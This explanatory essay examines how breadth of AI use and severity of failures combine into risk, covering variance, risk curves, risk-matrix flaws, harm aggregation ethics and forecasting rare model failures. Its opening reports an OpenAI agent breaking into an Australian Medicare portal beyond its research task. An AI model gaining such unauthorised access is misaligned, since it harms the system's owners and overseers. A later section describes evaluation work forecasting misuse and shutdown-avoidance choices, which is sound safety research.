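Early on June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent that someone had asked to research medical spending broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance scheme. It had first tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs these events from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

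Exposure was about as narrow as it can be. The *Terms of Reference* from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) describes the model the agent ran on as non-public. OpenAI was using its models for internal training and evaluation at the time, according to its *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Under the Joint Research Centre's metric, a model the public cannot use would have a public reach of zero.

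The portal held aggregate figures on health spending and drug subsidies, and researchers and academics often used it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026). The agent took both public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information, deleted data or kept its access. The government closed the portal and moved the data to more secure systems.

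OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by August 12, after a review of billions of training and evaluation runs. It notified the government on September 10, 83 days after the breach, by emailing an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff opened the email about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

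Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, called the breach's impact "relatively minor" but the delay in reporting it utterly unacceptable, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). He also told reporters that the information was not particularly sensitive and had since become public. As far as the government knew, this was the first time an AI agent had gained unauthorised access to its systems. In November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that the direct implications had been minor but that "in other areas there might be more serious implications", Information Age reported. By then the government was planning a dedicated AI safety regulator.

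Albanese's point is about how severe the harm could have been. Services Australia holds personal information on about 27.5 million people, according to Andrew Wallace MP's *Albanese Government failing to protect personal data* (2026), an opposition politician's press release about an audit. If the agent had found a way into those records, the breadth of the model's use and its failure rate would have been the same, but millions of people might have permanently lost their privacy. The 83-day delay added little damage because the statistics were harmless, but if patient records had leaked, the patients would have spent nearly three months unaware of it.

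The official accounts don't show that the agent came close to patient records. Hoffmann and Frase distinguish harm that happened from "harm issues", where harm reasonably could have happened, and reserve "near-miss" for cases in which only luck or an unusual intervention prevented it. The breach looks like a harm issue for patient data, and probably not a near-miss. The breach is good evidence that one contact with an unreleased model can have serious consequences for a government, but weaker evidence about how much damage such contacts usually do.

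### What severity scales measure

Hoffmann and Frase's 2023 framework sorted harms into categories but did not grade them. Hoffmann and Frase planned to add severity and spread as separate dimensions, because some incidents affect only people nearby while others affect every user of an online service.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates cases from a public database of AI incidents. It uses 13 categories of harm, each with five levels from negligible to catastrophic. According to the tracker's *Harm Taxonomy*, ten of the categories build on CSET's taxonomy, and the other three are psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. A language model assigns the levels, and its ratings match the consensus of human experts about as closely as two experts' ratings match each other.

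Saeri and colleagues used a similar scale in a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds, read one another's reasons and may revise their answers. The full rubric, which MIT FutureTech published, covers ten kinds of harm and draws on work by CSET and Simon Mylius. Three of the ten show how it works:

| Level | Physical harm | Direct financial loss | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
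| Negligible | None to minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | More than 1 million people affected |
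| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion or more | Total surveillance state or global loss of privacy |

Most of the levels measure total harm, although their names suggest how badly each person is harmed. If a company leaks the same details about each customer, the leak is minor with 900 customers, substantial with 900,000 and severe with two million, even though no single customer is worse off. In the column for physical harm, the two lowest levels separate slight injuries from grave ones. Higher levels can differ only in the number of victims, because nothing worse than death can happen to any one of them.

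The financial column has the same property. A billing chatbot that overcharges two million customers by a dollar each does substantial harm, and so does a medical chatbot whose advice kills one patient. A loss of $50 billion fits no level. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the anchors may not be equivalent across kinds of harm. For example, they say a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

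The experts rated the total harm that each of 24 risks would do over five years, which was a sensible measure for helping governments and companies set priorities. They gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm if nobody took further precautions. Their five most severe risks included false information as well as weapons and cyberattacks. One false answer seldom does as much damage as one attack, but the ratings also reflect how many people false information can reach. An analyst who used these ratings as consequence severity and then multiplied them by the number of users would count breadth twice.

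The Medicare breach would probably rate as negligible for privacy on this rubric because it involved no personal data. A leak of the agency's records on 27.5 million people would rate as severe.

Incident ratings also depend on what counts as one incident. Under the Delphi rubric, one accident that kills 100 people is severe, but if a chatbot contributes to 100 deaths in 100 separate cases, each case is substantial. The MIT tracker rates individual incidents, and its documentation warns that this misses diffuse harms that build up over many events.

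A count of the people affected can also mix those harmed with those merely exposed. If a leak exposes a million customers and thieves empty the accounts of 200, the first number measures how far the failure extended and the second how many people it hurt. Incident reports may not give both numbers. Members of the public and experts voluntarily submit the reports behind MIT's tracker, and MIT warns that these reports vary in quality and detail.

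Even a reliable count of victims does not show how severe the harm from each contact was, because one incident can include many contacts. The wrongful fraud accusations in the Netherlands are one incident, but the system assessed each family separately, so the damage from one contact is what one family lost.

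## How do breadth and severity combine into aggregate risk?

When a model is used for one purpose, expected harm is N × p × s, where N is the number of contacts, p is the failure rate and s is the average damage from a failure. For the payroll model described earlier, in its first use, as a drafting aid, expected harm is 10,000 × 0.01 × $20, or $2,000 a year.

Most models have several uses, and each use has its own N, p and s. The expected harm is then the sum over the uses:

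expected harm = N₁p₁s₁ + N₂p₂s₂ + N₃p₃s₃ + …

According to TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, engineers usually state the probability of an event per year, so multiplying it by the damage gives an expected loss per year, for example in euros. For an AI model, it is more convenient to state the failure rate per contact and the number of contacts per year, which keeps breadth separate.

### Why overall averages mislead

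Consider a chatbot that answers a million questions a month about two subjects:

| Subject | Contacts | Failure rate | Damage per failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipes | 900,000 | 2% | $1 | $18,000 |
| Tax | 100,000 | 0.1% | $1,000 | $100,000 |

The total is $118,000. An analyst without this breakdown might know that 1.81% of answers are wrong and that a wrong answer to the average question would cost $100.90. Multiplying a million contacts by these averages gives about $1.8 million, which is about 15 times the actual total. The calculation would be right only if the chatbot got tax questions wrong as often as recipe questions.

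The same method can also underestimate the total. If the chatbot got 2% of tax questions and 0.1% of recipes wrong, the true total would be about $2 million, but the method would give only $293,000.

Dividing the total damage by the number of failures does produce an average that works. In the original example, that average is $6.52, and 18,100 failures at $6.52 each come to $118,000. But the analyst needs the breakdown to calculate the average, and the average goes out of date when people use the chatbot differently. If the number of tax questions doubles, the expected harm rises to $218,000, while the old averages give about $130,000.

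A company that publishes only its number of users and one overall failure rate hasn't published enough for anyone to estimate harm. Averages can also mislead within a single use, such as tax advice. If a chatbot makes more tax mistakes in the languages of recent immigrants, and those users find a penalty harder to pay than others do, it does more harm than someone would estimate from its average failure rate and the average damage a mistake would do to a user.

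### How far can a year's total be from the average?

The total harm in any one year may differ greatly from the expected harm. Actuaries, who estimate losses for insurers, have the same problem. Their frequency-severity model separates a year's losses into K, the number of claims, and X, the size of a claim. A car insurer can then use one set of records to estimate how often its customers crash and another to estimate what repairs cost.

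If the sizes of claims are independent of one another and of the number of claims, the expected total is E[K] × E[X], where E means the average. The variance of the total, which is its average squared distance from the expected value, is

Var(total) = E[K] × Var(X) + Var(K) × E[X]²

The term with Var(X) comes from variation in claim size, and the term with Var(K) comes from variation in the number of claims per year. The standard deviation, which is the square root of the variance, has the same units as the damage and shows roughly how far a year's total tends to differ from the average.

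The formula is simpler if every failure of an AI model does the same damage s, because Var(X) is then zero and only the number of failures varies. Counting a contact as 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't gives a variance of p(1−p) per contact. If failures are independent, the variance of the number of failures in N contacts is N·p(1−p).

If failures tend to occur together, each contact also shares some variation with each of the other N−1 contacts. This adds N(N−1) terms of ρ·p(1−p), where ρ (the Greek letter rho) is the correlation between the failures of any two contacts. It is zero if the failures are independent and one if either all contacts fail or none do. Converting the number of failures into damage multiplies the variance by s², which gives

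Var(total) = N·p(1−p)·s²·[1+(N−1)ρ]

The expression in square brackets is the factor by which correlation increases the variance.

### Two systems with the same expected harm

System A is a widely used chatbot whose failures are mild. System B is a model used in 100 critical deployments, where failures are rare but very damaging. For B, N is the number of deployments and p is the chance that a given deployment fails during the year, regardless of how many instructions the model sends.

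| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| N | 1 billion contacts | 100 deployments |
| Failure rate (p) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Damage per failure (s) | 1 unit | 100,000 units |
| Expected number of failures | 10,000 | 0.1 |
| Expected harm | 10,000 units | 10,000 units |
| Standard deviation, independent failures | 100 units | About 31,600 units |
| Standard deviation, ρ = 0.001 | About 100,000 units | About 33,100 units |

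If failures are independent, A's annual damage is very predictable. Its standard deviation is only 1% of the expected value, so nearly every year brings between 9,700 and 10,300 units of damage. In about 90% of years, B has no failures and causes no damage. In most of the others, one deployment fails and causes 100,000 units of damage, so B's annual damage is never close to its average.

A correlation of 0.001 between failures raises B's standard deviation by about 5% but makes A's a thousand times larger. Independent failures largely cancel out, because some users have more than expected and others have fewer, so 100 times as many contacts makes the standard deviation only ten times as large. A shared cause affects all the contacts in the same direction, so its effects don't cancel, and the standard deviation eventually grows in proportion to the number of contacts.

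This takes little correlation. By the expression in square brackets, the variance doubles when ρ is about 1/N, which is one in a billion for A and about one in a hundred for B. A and B have the same standard deviation when ρ is roughly 0.0001.

However, a correlation of 0.001 means much stronger dependence in A than in B. If one of B's deployments has failed, the chance that another given deployment fails doubles, from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If one of A's contacts has failed, the chance that another given contact fails is about 100 times the usual rate. That chance would only double if ρ were about 0.00001. A's standard deviation would then be about 10,000 units, or 100 times its value with independent failures, but still less than a third of B's.

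Correlation therefore matters more to the broad system on either measure, but it doesn't always make that system more volatile than the other. Whether it does depends on how often A's failures share a cause, such as a flawed update, and that frequency can't be calculated from the formula.

### Scenarios and risk curves

A standard deviation doesn't show what a bad year looks like. Suppose A has no failures in 99 years out of 100, but once a century a faulty update makes one contact in 1,000 fail, causing a million failures that year. The expected harm is still 10,000 units a year and the standard deviation is close to 100,000, but a company that watched A for a decade would probably conclude that it was harmless.

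Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, argue that a single number can't describe a risk. They ask what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. Each scenario forms a "triplet" with its probability and consequence, and they define the risk as the whole set of triplets.

"On the Quantitative Definition of Risk" (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) calls it misleading to define risk as probability times consequence, because that would equate an unlikely disaster with a frequent nuisance. For example, multiplication can give the same risk for an AI system that rarely causes severe harm and one that often causes minor harm. Kaplan and Garrick prefer to say that risk is probability "and" consequence.

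To draw the set of triplets as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by damage and adds to each scenario's probability the probabilities of all the worse ones. The result is the chance of suffering at least a given amount of damage. For A and B, some points on the curves are these:

| Damage in a year | A, independent failures | A, one faulty update a century | B, independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
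| At least 5,000 units | Almost certain | 1% | 9.5% |
| At least 50,000 units | Practically zero | 1% | 9.5% |
| At least 150,000 units | Practically zero | 1% | 0.5% |
| At least 500,000 units | Practically zero | 1% | Under 1 in 10 million |

The systems in all three columns have the same expected harm. A government with an emergency fund of 120,000 units could cover the harm in any likely year of A with independent failures and in almost any year of B, but not in the year of the faulty update.

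Kaplan and Garrick say the best-known curves of this kind come from the *Reactor Safety Study*, a US assessment of the dangers of nuclear power. One of its graphs plots the frequency of accidents caused by people against the number of deaths, from ten to a million, with separate curves for causes such as air crashes and dam failures. Engineers call these F-N curves, for frequency and number. Both axes are logarithmic, with each step a factor of ten, because otherwise the rare disasters would be invisible next to the common accidents.

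An F-N curve for an AI model would count only deaths, so it would leave out nearly everything that goes wrong with System A. Like the incident ratings, it would depend on what counts as one event, so a chatbot that contributed to many deaths one at a time would have a high frequency at the left end of the curve and nothing at the right.

Kaplan and Garrick also show how to keep breadth and severity separate when both vary. They reproduce a table from a hearing on transporting spent nuclear fuel by train, which gives the chance that at least N people receive at least a dose D of radiation in an accident. The chance that at least 1,000 people receive at least the lowest dose in the table is about 12 in a million. For a dose 100,000 times as high, the chance is about 0.15 in a million. A similar table for an AI model could show the chance that at least 1,000 users lose at least $10, or at least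 $10,000, in a year. It would be far more informative than an incident's total loss, but someone would have to estimate every cell.

Critics of the *Reactor Safety Study* objected that no list of scenarios is complete. Kaplan and Garrick reply by adding a category for everything the analysts haven't thought of. They assign it a probability based on the available evidence, including the fact that no such event has happened so far. If an AI model has been in use for six months, the absence of such events is weak evidence that they are unlikely.

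The probabilities on the list also differ in quality. Kaplan and Garrick use "frequency" for a result countable in repeated trials and "probability" for a degree of belief. If A's failures are independent, its failure rate is close to a frequency, since a billion contacts produce about 10,000 failures a year. B would run for ten years on average before its first failure, so an estimated failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is mostly a belief. If the true rate were 1 in 200, B's expected harm would be 50,000 units. For this reason Kaplan and Garrick recommend a family of curves rather than a single one, to show how uncertain the analyst is.

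### What goes wrong with risk matrices

Many organisations use a simpler method. They rate the frequency and severity of each risk, often from 1 to 5, and multiply the scores or look up the combination in a coloured grid called a risk matrix. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10%) of randomly chosen pairs of risks.

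A risk matrix can also put risks in the wrong order. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats Cox's example of two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour, and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the highest frequency rating. But a one-ounce spill counts as negligible, so the first leak is rated a medium risk, while a ten-pound spill is serious enough to make the second a high risk. The first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second, despite its lower rating.

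The same thing can happen when an organisation multiplies scores. Suppose a city scores two flaws in its chatbot for frequency and damage, on scales where each step raises the upper limit tenfold. Up to 10 failures a year scores 1, up to 100 scores 2, and so on. Damage of up to $10 scores 1, up to $100 scores 2, and up to $1,000 scores 3.

| Flaw | Failures a year | Damage per failure | Product of scores | Harm a year |
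|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong bus times | 8,000 (score 4) | $5 (score 1) | 4 | $40,000 |
| Wrong parking rules | 20 (score 2) | $200 (score 3) | 6 | $4,000 |

The city would fix the parking rules first, although the bus times do ten times as much harm.

The scores are ordinal, so they give the order of the levels but not the distances between them. Krisper points out that nobody would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but that multiplying seems plausible once numbers replace the words. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher, found an example in guidance from the UK's aviation regulator, where the numbers imply that one combination of ratings is exactly twice as risky as another. When each level stands for a tenfold increase, adding the scores is more sensible than multiplying them. But adding gives five for both of the chatbot's flaws, so it replaces the wrong ranking with a tie.

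More careful scoring can't remove the problem entirely. On a graph of severity against probability, points with the same expected harm lie on a downward-sloping curve, because a less likely event has to be more severe to do the same harm on average. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that the edges of a matrix's cells can't follow these curves because they are horizontal and vertical. As a result, some points in a higher-rated cell will represent less risk than some points in a lower-rated one.

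Cox considers a colouring defensible only if every red risk is larger than every green one, a small change cannot move a risk straight from green to red, and risks of equal size have the same colour as far as a grid allows. Only one three-colour scheme for a three-by-three matrix meets these conditions. All the cells for low severity or low probability are green, the cell for high severity and high probability is red, and the other three are yellow. On this matrix, System A would be green because its failures are mild, and System B because its failures are rare. A regulator that acted only on yellow and red would ignore both, however many contacts A had.

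Risk matrices do worst when the more severe risks are rarer. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains a simple case in which a matrix has two levels for frequency and two for severity. A risk counts as medium if one is high and the other is low, and as low if both are low.

Suppose both scales run from 0 to 1, with the dividing line at 0.5, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. An event with a severity of 0.6 then has a frequency of 0.15. Its risk, frequency times severity, is 0.09, which falls in the matrix's medium category. An event that scores 0.375 on both scales has a higher risk, 0.14, but falls in the low category. The same reversal occurs whenever one event is rated medium and the other low, so tossing a coin would identify the larger risk in these pairs more often than using the matrix. This weakness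 is particularly relevant to AI because widely used chatbots with mild failures and critical systems with rare, severe ones form a similar pattern.

To test how much ranking errors matter in practice, Vatanpour and colleagues applied a risk matrix to 12 infections that Canadians could catch from donated blood. The severe infections were generally rare and the common ones mild. The matrix ranked the low and medium risks in the right order, but its "low" category included risks that differed by a factor of 1,000. To find a wrong ranking, they had to generate artificial data points from the pattern in the real ones, because years of blood screening had left no high risks to test. They advise using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them.

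Their data also show a problem with multiplying frequency by severity instead of using scores. They gave HIV a severity of 100,000 and TT virus, a very common infection with little effect, a severity of 10. Because TT virus was 300,000 times as frequent in their data, its calculated risk was 30 times that of HIV. The frequencies were estimates from health records, but the severities were the researchers' judgements. If they had given HIV a severity of 10,000,000, its calculated risk would have been higher than that of TT virus.

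#### Ordinal measures of harm from AI

Some researchers want to rank harms from AI without using numbers like these. *AI Harmonics* argues that numerical severity scores are often arbitrary, partly because curators of the same incident database may rate one incident differently. Its method uses only the order of the severity levels. It calculates an index of how unevenly the incidents in each category of harm are distributed across those levels. The index is related to the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. Political and physical harms had the highest concentration, and the order of the categories remained stable when the researchers added errors to the ratings.

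*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the approach to 1,498 incidents from the MIT AI Incident Tracker. For each of ten types of harm, every incident has separate ratings for direct harm, indirect harm and harm that the rater inferred from the description. Combining the three ratings into one score beforehand would lose information, so Giudici and colleagues use versions of the Gini index that work with several ratings at once. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms scored highest.

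These methods avoid multiplying frequency scores by severity scores, but they measure how concentrated harm is across incidents rather than how much harm to expect. A Gini coefficient for income stays the same if everyone's income rises tenfold, and a concentration score for harm likewise doesn't show the total amount. A type of harm may score high because a few incidents are severe and nearly all the others involve no harm of that type. Giudici and colleagues say only that the results may help identify categories that deserve a closer look.

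The tracker also has fields for the number of people involved, but the indices don't use them, so breadth counts only if the rater considered it when choosing the severity level. To compare System A with System B, an analyst would still need at least rough estimates of N, p and s.

### Do small harms add up to a large one?

Calculating expected harm requires a common unit for different kinds of damage. In the comparison of A and B, one failure of B counts as much as 100,000 failures of A. This is straightforward if both systems only cost people money. But suppose that each failure of B kills one person and each failure of A causes a moment's annoyance. Over ten years, B would kill one person on average and A would annoy 100,000. An engineer with time to fix only one of the systems would have to decide which harm is worse.

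The two systems have equal expected harm only if a death is exactly as bad as 100,000 brief annoyances, and few people would accept that. An analyst could give a death more weight, but as long as that weight is finite, A will be the worse system once it has enough users.

#### Norcross's defence of adding up

The philosopher Alastair Norcross accepts this conclusion. In *Comparing Harms* (1997), he argues that people who judge actions by their consequences should reject the claim that one premature death is worse than any number of mild headaches.

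The argument proceeds through harms of decreasing severity. It would surely be worse for a very large number of people to be severely mutilated than for one person to die. It would be worse still if an even larger number suffered something slightly less bad than mutilation. The steps continue through broken ankles and mild sprains to mild headaches. If each outcome is worse than the one before it, and "worse than" is transitive (when X is worse than Y and Y is worse than Z, X is worse than Z), then some number of mild headaches is worse than one death.

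Avoiding the conclusion requires rejecting a step or giving up transitivity. Rejecting the step from death to mutilation would mean that one death is worse than the mutilation of everyone in the universe. Giving up transitivity can leave no best option. Norcross imagines a tram driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches. If the death is better than the broken legs, the broken legs better than the headaches, and the headaches better than the death, then every option is worse than another.

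Norcross adds that most people already accept some deaths for the sake of convenience. A nationwide speed limit of 50 miles an hour in the United States would almost certainly save many lives, and the main drawback would be slower journeys, yet most people don't think the country is obliged to introduce one. Norcross thinks it makes no difference that nobody can name the people a lower limit would have saved.

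Another possible reply is that a government with a high speed limit only lets people die, while someone has to be killed to cure the headaches. Norcross answers that this explains the difference only if killing one person is worse than letting any number of people die. The reply also doesn't apply to A and B, because the engineer only chooses which of two harms to prevent.

On Norcross's view, the ranking of A and B depends on the numbers. If a death is as bad as a billion brief annoyances, B is 10,000 times as harmful as A, and the engineer should fix B. A would be as harmful as B at ten trillion contacts a year, which is fewer than a billion people would make if each used a chatbot 30 times a day.

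#### Scanlon's transmitter room

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon uses a famous example to argue against adding up small harms (quoted in Bertram, 2006, *Philosophers and the World Cup*). Electrical equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station and is giving him extremely painful shocks. Rescuers can free him only by turning off the transmitter for 15 minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching. The match will last another hour, and his injury won't get worse if they wait. Scanlon thinks they should free Jones at once, however many viewers there are.

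Scanlon's contractualism holds that an act is wrong if any principles that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism* explains, each person may object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't combine to outweigh one large one. No single viewer's complaint about missing 15 minutes of football is as strong as Jones's complaint about an hour of shocks.

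Bertram doubted that most people would share Scanlon's conviction about the case. One reader of Bertram's post suggested that the example is weak because Jones suffers a harm while the viewers only lose a benefit. That objection doesn't apply to A and B, since both systems do harm, although a moment's annoyance is a very slight harm.

If the engineer compares complaints one by one, the person B kills has a much stronger complaint than anyone A annoys. The engineer should then fix B, even if A has a trillion users.

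#### Voorhoeve's limited aggregation

Comparing complaints one by one can seem too strict when the smaller harms are serious. Many people think it is right to save a large number of people from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but wrong to let that person die to spare others a very minor harm, however many they are. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, proposes a principle that supports both judgements.

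In *On limited aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) describes limited aggregation as a view on which everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to help. A person's claim is stronger the more they would gain from help and the worse off they would be without it. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The right choice satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, weighted by strength. Scanlon's book also allows numbers to matter when the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one.

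Under Voorhoeve's principle, a moment's annoyance isn't relevant to a death, so the engineer should fix B however many people use A. If A's failures instead left people permanently bedridden, their claims would be relevant, and 100,000 of them would outweigh one death, so the engineer should fix A.

The principle is harder to apply to real systems, because one system can do several kinds of harm. Tomlin describes a choice between saving one person from death and saving ten people from severe impairment, where the principle favours the ten. Adding ten people with a mild impairment to each side can change the comparison, even though the additions are equal. If a mild impairment is relevant to a severe one but not to death, the ten added to the dying person's side count, because they are weighed against severe impairments, while the ten added to the other side don't, because they are weighed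 against a death.

Measuring every claim against the strongest one on either side avoids this result, but Tomlin argues that it has counterintuitive consequences of its own. If B also caused minor injuries and A occasionally caused serious ones, for example, whether the engineer should count the minor injuries at all could depend on what else the other system did. Mann's *The relevance view* defends the approach against Tomlin, and Hart's *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* defends it against a similar objection from Joe Horton.

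#### When nobody knows who will die

The engineer is choosing between risks, not between one certain death and certain annoyance for 100,000 people. If a million people depend on B's deployments and are equally exposed to the danger, each has a 1 in 10 million chance of dying because of B in a given year. If the engineer compares complaints before anyone knows who the victim will be, each person's complaint is only about that small risk, so it is much weaker than a complaint about certain death.

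Norcross (1998), in *Great harms from small benefits grow*, uses small risks of death to argue that enough headaches can outweigh a death. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of dying, since five of them would die on average. It is also better for five million people each to run that risk than for all of them to have a moderate headache for a day. If both judgements are right, one death is better than five million such headaches.

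Fried (2015) argues in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualists can't avoid adding up harms and benefits across people once harms are uncertain. Nearly everything people do puts someone at some risk, so a rule that let one person's risk of serious harm override any number of small benefits would forbid most ordinary activity. Rules about risky conduct therefore have to let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. If Fried is right, a contractualist engineer also has to consider how many people A annoys before deciding to fix B.

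## Does wider use make the worst single outcome worse?

There are several reasons to think wider use of AI could make its worst single failure worse. Röttger and colleagues argue that reach alone does not plausibly cause catastrophes, but that its harms are almost certainly occurring now. A regulator who accepted this might treat breadth as a source of many mild harms and look for disasters elsewhere, which would be a mistake if wider use also made the worst failure worse.

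Röttger and colleagues consider only risks that exist because many people use a particular model and that would disappear if few did. Most of these risks come from bias, such as the political slant described earlier or repeating gender stereotypes in stories. No single conversation of this kind is a disaster. The harm doesn't require malicious users or an advanced model, since any reasonably capable language model can be biased. Because such models already have very many users, the researchers conclude that the harm is under way. They contrast it with the dangers of the most capable models, such as help with cyberattacks, which could be catastrophic but may never materialise.

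Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, raises a similar concern. Claude talks with so many people at once that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

The evidence that these harms are occurring is the number of people who use the models, not a measured change in anyone's beliefs. A gradual harm could also be very large in total, but Röttger and colleagues don't estimate its size. Their examples are all tendencies that appear in ordinary conversations, and they don't discuss failures so rare that only a widely used model is likely to produce them.

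### Rare failures and large numbers

Suppose a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to one query in 10 million. A developer who tests it on 1,000 queries has a 0.01% chance of seeing such an answer, but a billion queries after release would produce about 100 of them. The chance of at least one failure in n queries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the failure rate, so the developer would need about 30 million tests to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure before release.

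Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, where a model with a failure rate of one in a million receives a million queries a day and so produces one harmful output a day on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) concludes more generally that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

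High test scores can hide large differences in failure rates. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) compares models that all answer more than 99.9% of questions correctly on very easy tests, and finds that their failure rates differ by a factor of up to 2.4. The estimated rate for gpt-oss-20b was 0.0254%, which would produce about 254,000 failures in a billion queries of the same kind.

More failures don't make the typical failure any worse, but they can make the worst one worse. How much worse depends on how quickly failures become rarer as the damage increases. Consider three billing chatbots:

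| How the damage varies | Typical worst loss in 10,000 failures | Typical worst loss in 1 million failures |
|---|---|---|
| The company's software blocks any charge over $30, and losses often reach that limit | $30 | $30 |
| One failure in 10 costs over $10, one in 100 over $20, one in 1,000 over $30, and so on | $40 | $60 |
| One failure in 100 costs over $10, one in 10,000 over $100, one in a million over $1,000, and so on | $100 | $1,000 |

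With a hundred times as many failures, the worst loss is unchanged in the first row and ten times as large in the last. The average loss per failure does not change in any row.

Röttger and colleagues' claim is therefore safest for harms whose worst case is mild. If no conversation with a slanted chatbot can do much damage, a billion of them won't include a disastrous one. But if a model can do great damage in a single interaction, wider use makes such an interaction more likely. Wider use doesn't give the model that ability, so in a narrow sense reach alone still doesn't cause the damage.

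### Forecasting failures that no test has found

Few developers can run 30 million tests for every kind of failure, but they can estimate how close each test came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, proposed a way to do this. A language model's answers vary at random, so it might answer the same query safely 9,999 times and dangerously once. A query's elicitation probability is the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. A single safe answer doesn't show whether this probability is zero or one in a hundred.

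The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among all the queries in a deployment. If one query has a probability of 0.3 and all the others are close to zero, the worst-query risk is 0.3. The aggregate risk is the probability of at least one bad answer if the model answers each query once:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the elicitation probabilities of the n queries. The aggregate risk can be high even if the worst-query risk is low. If a million queries each have an elicitation probability of one in a million, the aggregate risk is 63%.

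Despite its name, worst-query risk measures how likely a failure is, not how much damage it would do. How damaging the measured failure would be depends on which behaviour the developer looks for.

The forecasts use extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Engineers use it to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises. They then look at S(ψ), the share of queries that score above ψ. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share is close to a straight line among the highest scores:

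log S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The method fits a and b to the ten highest test scores and extends the line. One query in n should then score above −(log n + b)/a, where a is negative. Converting that score back into a probability gives the forecast worst-query risk for n queries.

Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10⁻⁶ (one in a million), and one in 1,000 has a probability of at least 10⁻⁴ (one in 10,000). The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4. If this trend continues, it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold, to about 2.7 for 10,000 queries and 1.8 for 100,000. The worst of 100,000 queries should then produce the behaviour about once in 60 attempts, compared with about once in 10,000 for the worst of the 1,000 test queries.

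#### How accurate were the forecasts?

To test the method on misuse, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries on each of 19 dangerous topics. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk from the worst query among 90,000, and 86% of the forecasts were between one tenth of the true value and ten times it.

Across all the test and deployment sizes they tried, the share was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% outside the range must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude.

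The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. An unbiased method would be too low half the time. Overestimating is safer for a developer deciding whether to release a model, but the overestimates tended to grow as the forecasts extended further beyond the test.

The method also worked when nobody was trying to misuse the model. Jones and colleagues gave Claude different standing instructions, such as to act as a health assistant, and then asked it multiple-choice questions about topics such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. They forecast the highest probability of a bad choice under any of the instructions, with an average error of 5 percentage points.

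Most of the misuse results are based on the probability that the model answers with one particular sentence. This takes little compute, but it misses answers that give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled many answers to each query and checked them for a key term. The forecasts were still fairly accurate. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time.

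The forecasts also depend on only ten scores, so one lucky or unlucky test query can shift them considerably. The deployments were at most 1,000 times as large as the tests, but a popular chatbot may answer a million times as many queries in a day as its developer tested. The test and deployment queries also came from the same source, but real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail, and ordinary users find new uses for a model.

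### How the method has fared since

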